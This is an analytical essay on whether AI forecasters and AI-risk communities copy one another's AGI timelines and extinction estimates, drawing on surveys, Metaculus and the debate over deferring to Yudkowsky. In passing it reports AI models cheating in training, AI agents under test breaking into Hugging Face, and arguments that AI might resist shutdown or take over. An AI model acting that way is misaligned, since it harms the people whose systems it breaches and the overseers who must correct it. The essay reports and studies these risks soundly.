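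Between January 2024 and April 2025, the gap between their timelines shrank from eleven years to three, mostly because Lifland changed his. He plainly acknowledges that social influence contributed to his mid-2024 update. He had spent "a bunch of time" around people with shorter timelines, and doesn't remember what else changed his mind. They may have given him good arguments, in which case he was learning from them and not just deferring, but he can no longer tell.

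After that, it is harder to describe one as leading and the other as following. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his timeline estimate a year later, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him. He suspected that he was open to it because AI companies were gaining less from training ever larger models on text. Lifland's own estimate was still getting earlier at the time. Over the rest of 2025 both moved their estimates later, Lifland partly because he and his colleagues had found mistakes in their model rather than because of events in the world.

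July 2025 is therefore a little like the month when Ana corrected her spreadsheet. People who had relied on the model's output should have moved to later dates when its authors corrected it, while people with their own reasons for an early date could have stayed where they were. Unfortunately, nobody seems to have recorded readers' dates before and after the correction, and other news that summer could also have changed them.

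In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one reader put the median for AGI at 2032–2033, perhaps a year earlier than at the start of 2025. The reader had been impressed by how cheaply AI reached the standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and expected companies to afford far more computing by 2035. Over the same year, Kokotajlo's estimate moved later, from 2027 to 2030, so the reader did not get the direction of the change from him.

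### Did readers take the scenario for a forecast?

In *AI 2027*, 2027 was the authors' modal year, the year they thought most likely. A mode can be much earlier than a median when a distribution has a long tail of later dates. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's curve for AI at least as good as top experts peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

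A footnote in the original *AI 2027* scenario stated that the medians were somewhat longer, but few people who hear about the scenario will read its footnotes. After Kokotajlo and his colleagues released a new model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained that this article and several others had compared the old mode with a new median, or with the new model's output. Some had also presented a date calculated from Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view, because the model's website displayed Lifland's by default.

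These mistakes exaggerate how much anyone changed their mind. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Someone who compared the year in the title with Lifland's new median would see a delay of more than seven years. The authors accepted some of the blame because they hadn't reported the old medians or the new mode prominently. They contacted each publication, but only one replied, denying any error.

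The newspapers repeated the year without the meaning its authors gave it, and a copied mistake like this makes borrowing easy to identify. It is good evidence about journalists who read a popular scenario, but members of AI-risk communities had better access to the authors' real views. In early 2025 Kokotajlo told LessWrong readers that his median was now 2028, and forum users later questioned him and his colleagues about the difference between that date and the scenario's.

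Yudkowsky disliked the title of "AI 2027" because he thought it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term attention. He said he had long told people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. He remembered arguing for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but even that option had a web address containing 2027 when the team voted on titles.

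### Did other forecasters follow Kokotajlo in 2026?

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over about five years. They treated these methods as independent and thought their agreement strengthened the evidence.

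Timeline models, Metaculus forecasts and surveys of AI researchers are less independent than they look. Many of the models build partly on Cotra's. A commenter in the dispute over Open Philanthropy thought that Metaculus draws a disproportionate share of its forecasters from people who work in AI and from rationalists and effective altruists worried about it. The surveys are the best of the three for distinguishing shared news from copying, since their respondents are AI researchers in general. Their median date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, which would be odd if most of them took their dates from the most respected people there.

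The same difficulty can arise within one person's forecast. In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder milestone. One method extrapolated from the length of tasks AI can complete, another from how much AI speeds up programmers, and the third from AI companies' revenue. He had guessed the parameters without calculating the results, and became somewhat more confident when the results agreed. But he supplied the guesses for all three methods, which also shared most of one larger model. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already thought.

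Kokotajlo's change of direction in April 2026 offers a sharper test of whether people follow him. After a year of moving his timelines later, he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project. They share a model, and much of their evidence was new data from METR, so it would have been surprising if only one of them had moved.

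Between November 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus users' forecast for the first "weakly general AI" moved from November 2027 to August 2028. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast to an earlier date in April 2026, so if Metaculus users mostly followed him, theirs should have moved earlier by July.

The shift looks smaller when measured as a waiting time. In November 2025 Metaculus users expected to wait two years, and eight months later they expected to wait about 25 months. Most of the nine-month delay came from time passing without the AI appearing, so they hadn't grown much more sceptical. But they also hadn't followed Kokotajlo, whose expected wait for the Automated Coder fell from nearly four years to a little over two.

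Metaculus users were also answering a different question. To count as weakly general there, a single system has to pass several specific tests, including learning to play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A forecaster could agree with Kokotajlo about coding and still expect a long wait before anyone builds a system that meets every condition or bothers to demonstrate it. There are only two readings, so users may have moved their forecasts to earlier dates in April and back to later ones by July.

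The Metaculus date had already moved later during 2025, from about January 2027 in the middle of the year to November 2027 in November. Kokotajlo's estimate also moved later that year, but the two diverged once he began moving his earlier. This is evidence against the crowd simply copying one forecaster, which the 2025 data alone might have suggested. Metaculus users could still be borrowing from several people, or taking more notice of Kokotajlo on questions closer to his own.

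### One report, many new dates

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how fast AI was progressing at Anthropic. Within days, several of the people others defer to most announced much more alarming forecasts.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR had concluded Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI itself. They calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. (This roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers.) In the update, all six authors expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

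All six forecasters moved their dates in the same direction at the same time, for a reason they stated openly, which looks much more like a response to shared evidence than like copying. But they belong to one team with a shared model, so their new dates shouldn't be counted as six separate reasons for alarm. The change also depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

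Most readers couldn't check that estimate either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence because it was proprietary. Outsiders could read METR's conclusion and some of its reasoning but had to take METR's word for the rest. Accepting the report therefore meant both following new evidence and deferring to METR. METR may well deserve that trust, since its researchers saw data that nobody else outside Anthropic could. Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed much more concrete evidence.

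The alarmed experts also know one another well. Mother Jones calls the field a small world and mentions that Cotra and Paul Christiano, two of the three people it quotes at the top of the article, are married. They can still reason separately, but each has surely heard the other's arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

Christiano based his view on more than METR's report. In lectures that November, collected as Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he cited AI's progress in mathematics, the growing tendency of AI models to cheat in training, and the July attack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This estimate isn't directly comparable to the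 22% he published in 2023, because it assumes less caution than he hopes people will show. Listeners could examine much of his evidence for themselves and decide whether it supported his conclusion.

Some influential people didn't simply follow the shift in forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought the new forecasts moved in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. He also thought many people should have changed their estimates months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing, and he asked whether people had really needed METR to confirm it. If he is right, those people were waiting for someone they trusted to interpret evidence that was already available.

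Ramez Naam, a writer outside the AI safety community, used different data to reject forecasts of short timelines. He argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI could complete in real work at OpenAI and Google were much shorter than the benchmarks suggested. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI had grown far more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart implied. He used little data from Anthropic because he thought the company hadn't released enough. METR's estimate and his criticism therefore draw largely on different companies, and both could be accurate for the companies they cover.

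Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access much like an employee's, so there may soon be another estimate. If it comes out near 1.3, people who moved their dates earlier because of the first report should move them back. Anyone who keeps a 2027 date should be able to name other evidence for it.

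## Do people outside these communities reach different numbers?

Estimates from people outside AI-risk communities can help test whether members copied their numbers from one another. Suppose Ana's colleagues at a research institute share her estimate of 2032, perhaps because they copied it. If most of twenty engineers who have never heard of Ana also say 2032, she can't be the reason, so the date has some independent support even if all her colleagues copied it. If the engineers say 2050, the result is less informative, because Ana's colleagues may have copied a bad date or Ana may know something the engineers don't.

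### Did months of argument change anyone's mind?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. Participants first made their estimates alone and then argued in teams, and the institute rewarded explanations that others found persuasive.

By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. For the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 2.1% and 12%. The two groups' forecasts had hardly moved closer together.

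If the experts and superforecasters deferred readily, their estimates should have converged, because each group could see what the other thought. They may still have deferred to others in their own group. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the group with more ties to AI-risk communities gave the higher estimates.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and the institute had found its experts through Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

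The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The sceptics mostly didn't expect AI to go badly wrong this century, but when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, their median was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

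### When do outsiders expect AGI?

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that since 2016 has questioned researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 of these researchers, about 15% of those reached. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

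AI Impacts' fourth survey, run in December 2024 but not published until September 2026, analysed answers from 1,580 authors. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the date had moved to 2042.

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In June 2026 the institute reported a median AGI date of 2050 for these experts and 2047 for a group of superforecasters. Some people with closer ties to AI-risk communities give much earlier dates. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that respondents to its forecasting survey had a median of 2030.

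| Who answered | When | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at AI conferences | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Authors at AI conferences | December 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
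| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project's respondents | 2025 | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Leaders at the AI safety summit | February 2026 | AI could fully automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |

The outsiders clearly haven't adopted the insiders' dates, since their own are about nine to twenty years later. Their estimates therefore provide little independent support for expecting AGI around 2030, but they do support the weaker claim that AGI may well arrive within a few decades.

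The expert panel's dates may be even later than they look. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, and it would reach 50% some time after that.

The panel is also predicting its own future opinion, because its members estimate when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The institute once misreported a similar forecast as a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone certain that progress would be slower could still give that answer. After a critic called titotal objected, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, an EA Forum post.

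### How much does the wording matter?

The conference authors' answers also depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. In the 2024 survey, people asked when machines could do every *task* gave a date of 2042, while those asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable gave 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job.

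Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and couldn't fully explain it. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have imagined employers having to adopt the machines, though they were told to consider only what was feasible. Sarma and colleagues seem to make the same mistake when they describe the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment.

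A smaller change in wording moved the date by 17 years. In 2023, half the authors estimated how many years it would take for the chance of machines doing every task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first method gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second gave a 50% chance within 34 years.

An analyst who later pooled the different versions found that the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers for 2048 running from 1% to 60%.

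The nine-year gap between the conference authors' 2042 and the summit leaders' 2033 could easily come from differences in how the questions were worded. The conference authors also answered 14 months earlier, and their date had been moving closer to the present with each survey. A fair comparison would require asking both groups the same question in the same month.

### How much danger do AI researchers see?

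In 2023 the median conference author gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. By December 2024 the median had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents move to the higher figure. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median there.

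The summit leaders' median was 25% for a similar outcome before 2100, and about a quarter of the conference authors gave at least that much. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, in which the middle half of answers ran from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Its members do seem to agree that the risk isn't negligible. That gives some outside support to the communities' basic concern, but much less to a p(doom) of 25% or 50%.

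These estimates are sensitive to wording too. In 2023 a separate group of authors gave a median 10% chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same disaster. That figure should have been no higher than the 5% for AI advances in general, because losing control of AI is only one way it could cause the disaster. Grace and colleagues also mention a more extreme example from the tournament researchers, who found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how they asked the question. People gave much lower figures when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

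Some alarming results are about disasters much smaller than those p(doom) refers to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, surveyed in late 2025, judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. In that survey, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or losses of $100 billion. Someone could expect several of these and still have a p(doom) near zero.

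The conference authors' answers in 2023 offer a test of whether they got their worries from AI-risk communities, because two widely publicised open letters warned about advanced AI that year. If the authors readily copied prominent people's fears, their estimates of extinction risk should have risen, but the median stayed at 5% and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Over the same period, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, their forecast date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years earlier. This looks more like a response to new AI systems than to new warnings, although only 149 people had answered the extinction question in 2022.

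Authors who took their first degree in Asia also expected such machines 11 years earlier than the others did, and their median extinction risk was 10%, compared with 5% for the others. Effective altruism and rationalism developed mainly in Britain and the United States, so if those movements were the main source of concern, researchers who trained there should probably have been more worried. This is only weak evidence, because some of the graduates of Asian universities may have moved to those countries later.

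### Do the sceptics just not know the arguments?

For his survey on why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew several ideas from machine learning and AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

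About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That endorsement is weaker than it sounds, because 43% of the sample agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Field found two loose clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a tool they could control, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn them off. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control and would develop a drive to preserve itself.

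The people least worried about AI also tended to know least about AI safety. The survey covered instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, and another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that has become more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

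Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. A person who has never considered why an AI might resist being switched off could easily assume that the off switch will work. If Field is right, many of the conference authors haven't examined the communities' arguments, so their lower estimates tell us little about whether those arguments are good.

The same results could mean that reading one group's literature makes people adopt its conclusions. Most people who write about instrumental convergence are worried about it, and a reader may pick up the worry along with the term. Homeopaths know more homeopathic vocabulary than doctors do, but that doesn't make them more trustworthy about homeopathy. In that case, experts who know the literature are partly repeating what they read, and their concern shouldn't count as independent support.

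A similar argument can be made about the people who worry. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised idea from machine learning, were more likely to say that AGI was too far away to worry about (correlation 0.28). Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). If the second correlation shows that sceptics are ignorant of AI safety, the first could equally show that people who worry about AGI are ignorant of machine learning.

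Both correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The ten or so safety researchers could also have produced most of that correlation. They were about one and a half standard deviations less likely than the others to think the risks overstated. If they were also that much more familiar with instrumental convergence, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity and answers were unrelated among everyone else.

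The survey included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Both explanations imply that reading the literature makes people more worried, either because the literature is right or because it is one-sided. The experiment gives neither explanation much support. It doesn't refute them either, because only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 for each passage, and reading a short excerpt is very different from spending years on the subject.

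### Do outsiders influence one another?

AI researchers are also influenced by their teachers, their colleagues and the fashions of their field. If a whole generation learned that talk of AGI was unserious, their late dates could owe as much to deference as anyone's early dates. Their answers vary widely, which suggests that they haven't settled on one date, though many seem to think they agree. In a 2023 survey, 44% of the researchers asked said they didn't disagree much with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task.

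Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a newspaper survey that asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. The three most pessimistic respondents gave 60–80%, and all three were mathematics professors at the same university in Gothenburg. They may have reached their views separately, but it would be unwise to count them as three unrelated experts. Others thought the risk was low, and some said nobody knew enough to give a number.

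Some methods encourage people to influence one another. The 272 experts on AI risks took part in a Delphi study, in which people usually see a summary of the group's answers before they revise their own. Seeing the summary can help them correct mistakes, but their final answers are no longer independent.

The conference surveys aren't fully separate from AI-risk communities either. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey, and its acknowledgements list Cotra, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt among those who helped. The respondents who agreed to be named included a few well-known AI safety researchers, such as Neel Nanda. They were too few to affect the medians much, but people worried about extinction helped decide which questions thousands of other researchers would answer.

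### Are people worried because they joined the field?

Some people may have joined AI safety because they were already worried. Suppose that, of 1,000 students, 100 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and the rest put it at 2%. If 20 of the worried students and 9 of the others go into AI safety, the median estimate will be 30% in the field and 2% among the students who did something else. This gap would come entirely from who joined, though someone comparing the two groups might attribute it to the specialists copying one another or learning from their study of the subject.

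A public event at Harvard shows how strong this effect might be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's answers to a question adapted from the 2023 conference survey. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the conference authors. The paper lists self-selection among the likely reasons, along with slightly different wording and the rapid progress of AI in the two years between the surveys.

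Conference authors who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, and those who had thought little about them gave 5%. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject more because they are worried. They also report a much larger difference in the share who gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, which was 71% among those who had thought a lot and 34% among those who had thought little. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their finding that only 38% of all respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, so the smaller difference is probably a better guide.

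Selection also affects the conference surveys. Someone who thinks that more capable AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to spend a career building it, so conference authors may be less worried than equally knowledgeable people who chose other work. The surveys also tend to miss researchers at the leading AI companies, who can see the newest systems first but now publish less.

These surveys ask people what they think after they have chosen a career. Measuring how much of the gap comes from selection would require asking students for their estimates before they choose, then asking the same people again several years later. If those who went into AI safety were just as worried at the start, selection would explain most of the gap. If they started with the same views as everyone else, they must have changed their minds after joining, and researchers could then ask whether the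 arguments or their colleagues had changed them.

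## How much weight should a leading figure's estimate get?

Yudkowsky's declaration in 2022 that humanity had lost the fight against AI set off the fullest public dispute these communities have had about deference. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought many people had become more frightened than they needed to be, partly because the declaration came from Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk deserves no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

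Garfinkel began with what happens if a community wrongly believes that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. It will neglect other dangers, its members will become anxious, and outsiders will think it is a cult. Newcomers are especially likely to adopt the belief because they know least about the range of opinion. They can get it directly from Yudkowsky or through a cascade, by trusting people who trust him. They have good reasons to trust him, since he has probably spent more time on AI risk than anyone else and he developed many of the arguments. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's record of predictions at least offset those reasons.

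In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using little computing power to build an AI that would learn to rewrite itself and then transform the world. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more, and his view fits what has happened since much better. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to write out common sense by hand, which now looks like a dead end. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, though Garfinkel thinks the arguments still had important gaps at that point.

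Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something. A list of misses shows that a forecaster can be badly wrong, but not how often. Six misses could come from 12 bold predictions or from 60, and someone who never made a bold prediction would have no such misses to list.

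Some readers thought it unfair to bring up the nanotechnology forecast, and one compared it to digging up a bad school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people of that age conclude that a new technology will kill everyone within about a decade and then spend years working to prevent it. The forecast also closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022. That makes it fair evidence of a tendency to overconfidence, though it doesn't show how strong the tendency still was more than 20 years later.

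After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that his post had not done enough to support its central claim. He said he would have either dropped the claim or explained how to weigh Yudkowsky's bad predictions against his long experience. He would also have told readers that his examples were the ones that came to mind after he had read old essays and mailing lists and formed a poor impression. But he still thought people were deferring, citing the strong reaction to Yudkowsky's declaration, which contained few new arguments. The reaction suggests deference, but readers may have been responding to the news that a founder of the field had given up hope, without changing their own estimates.

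### Is a mixed record the price of original ideas?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, replied that Yudkowsky was one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject, and that people with cleaner records mostly had them because they had never made big claims. He argued that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that anyone who attempts it will have a mixed track record. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. But he thought people should use deference mainly to decide which ideas to take seriously, and that by that standard most effective altruists gave Yudkowsky too little weight.

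Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. The first person to take seriously the idea that covid escaped from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it did. Pioneers may become attached to their theories, and some are early only because they were overconfident before the evidence came in. Someone who dismissed an idea and later accepted it, as Karnofsky did with AI risk, has at least shown that they can change their mind. Garfinkel still thought pioneers deserved somewhat more deference, other things being equal. He thought the community had settled that AI risk was worth taking seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

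Ngo also pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade, and considered this better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post. The strength of that evidence depends on why they moved. Their agreement partly confirms his judgement if they had watched AI improve, or had examined his arguments and found them sound. But if they moved because they trusted him, treating their agreement as a point in his favour counts Yudkowsky's opinion twice.

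Garfinkel used a thought experiment to separate influence from reliability. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written the same work but published none of it, and that a freak magnetic storm had planted the same ideas in his readers' brains. Yudkowsky would then have had no effect on the world, but someone who later found his papers would have just as much reason to trust his estimates as readers do now.

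Ngo also worried about who would do well under Garfinkel's test. People who report all-things-considered views tend to sound better calibrated than those who report independent impressions. Listeners who give them more weight for this end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Kokotajlo's answers about the fairy who speeds up computers show the problem. His final 90% sounds more careful than his inside view of 99%, but a listener learns more from the 99% about what he had worked out for himself. Ngo thought it was hard to tell from outside whether Yudkowsky was worse calibrated than his colleagues or just never adjusted for other people's views in public.

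One commenter took a position between the two. They thought Yudkowsky was about the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk from 2004 to 2014, and still in the top ten after that. But they also thought he was overconfident, so they advised moving towards his probabilities without adopting them. A reader might then conclude "we're probably doomed" but not "99% chance of doom". The commenter also advised against deferring to his criticisms of other researchers, because he didn't seem to understand their positions well.

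### Can one person's number change a decision?

Ngo claimed that few decisions depend on anyone's exact probabilities. If Yudkowsky's figures were twice what they should be, he would give 90% to claims that deserve 45%. Ngo argued that in a field as uncertain as AI alignment, a factor of two should rarely lead a grantmaker to reject a project they would otherwise fund.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered with the example of biosecurity. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity matters for the long-term future only if AI doesn't wipe out humanity anyway. At a 99.99% chance of doom from AI, work to prevent such a pandemic keeps only one ten-thousandth of its value. Shah put doom below 50%, so by his estimate the work keeps more than half. A donor choosing between biosecurity and AI could therefore value the same biosecurity grant thousands of times more highly under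 Shah's estimate than under Yudkowsky's.

Ngo and Shah were measuring different things. Going from a 99.99% to a 50% chance of doom only halves the risk, but it makes survival 5,000 times as likely, and the value of the grant depends on survival.

The size of the effect also depends on how much the donor defers. Suppose a grant would be worth 100 points if AI posed no danger. The last column below is for a donor who gives 20% weight to Yudkowsky's estimate and 80% to the estimate of someone who thinks doom is 50% likely.

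| Yudkowsky's supposed p(doom) | Value to a donor who adopts it | Value to a donor who gives it 20% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 41 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 40 |

A donor who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate outright needs to know which figure he holds, because one makes the grant 500 times as valuable as the other. A donor who gives him a fifth of the weight hardly needs to know. For that donor, raising his share from 10% to 20% lowers the grant's value from about 45 points to 40, which matters only in a close decision. (Some other ways of averaging give extreme figures more influence.)

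Few donors could have said which figure was right. Even people who knew Yudkowsky's work well were arguing about how far to trust his estimate without knowing exactly what it was. Shah had heard 99.99% only second-hand. One participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was around 95%, and that the higher number left out "miracles", meaning the chance that he was being too pessimistic. Someone else inferred 96–98% from a survey answer, until another participant pointed out that the survey was anonymous.

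Ngo objected that anyone who defers to Yudkowsky about the danger should also defer to him about how much money can reduce it. If extra funding for AI safety achieves almost nothing, a donor has little reason to move money there from biosecurity, however likely doom is. Shah answered that some very expensive projects did make sense on Yudkowsky's view, such as paying the right people millions of dollars to spend a week seriously engaging with the arguments.

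Ngo also calculated how much deferring to Yudkowsky would change the appeal of a project that is valuable only if a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true. In his example, Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and Ngo gives them 10%. Ngo halved Yudkowsky's figure to 45% to correct for overconfidence, then gave it 30% of the weight and his own figure 70%. The result is about 20%, so paying special attention to Yudkowsky makes the project only twice as attractive as ignoring him would. Shah called this a crazy way to judge value for money. By the same method, one person who was 70% sure that the supporters of deworming were right and another who was 50% sure could differ only 1.4-fold about whether to fund it. In practice, people comparing two charities can easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much better one of them is.

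### Why borrow a whole outlook?

Ngo clarified the argument by explaining that he thought people should defer to whole worldviews instead of averaging probabilities. A worldview here is a connected set of beliefs about what is happening and what to do about it. He later set out the theory in full.

One of his examples is a student deciding whether to apply to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One adviser thinks she would very probably get in and regret it. Another thinks she has almost no chance, but would love it there. Suppose the first gives her a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy if she goes, and the second gives 10% and 90%. Each adviser then gives her a 9% chance of getting in and being happy. But if she defers equally to both by averaging their answers to each question separately, she gets 50% for each and a 25% chance of both, which is almost three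 times either adviser's estimate.

People who collect AI forecasts can easily combine estimates that rest on incompatible assumptions. Suppose Ana expects AGI in 2032 and thinks it will probably end in disaster because nobody will be ready. Emil expects it in 2058 and puts the risk at 5% because there will be decades to prepare. Someone who treats Ana as the expert on timelines and Emil as the expert on safety will conclude that AGI will arrive in 2032 with a 5% risk of disaster. Neither of them believes that, and Emil's own reasoning implies that the risk would be higher with so little time to prepare.

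Ngo proposed drawing up a complete plan based on each worldview and then looking for a compromise between them. He models this as a parliament in which each worldview gets votes in proportion to how much the decision-maker trusts it, to be used on the decisions that matter most under that worldview. A donor who gives Yudkowsky's outlook a tenth of the votes might let it direct a tenth of the budget. The 99.99% would then affect only how Yudkowsky's share is spent, so it wouldn't wipe out the biosecurity budget.

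Ngo would give each worldview votes according to how well its past advice would have worked out, using the accuracy of its predictions only as a rough guide. His example is an imaginary futurist who foresees that computing power will drive AI progress but believes that individuals can't change the future. This futurist would score well as a forecaster but have no useful advice to give. Conversely, an overconfident person might still rank the options correctly.

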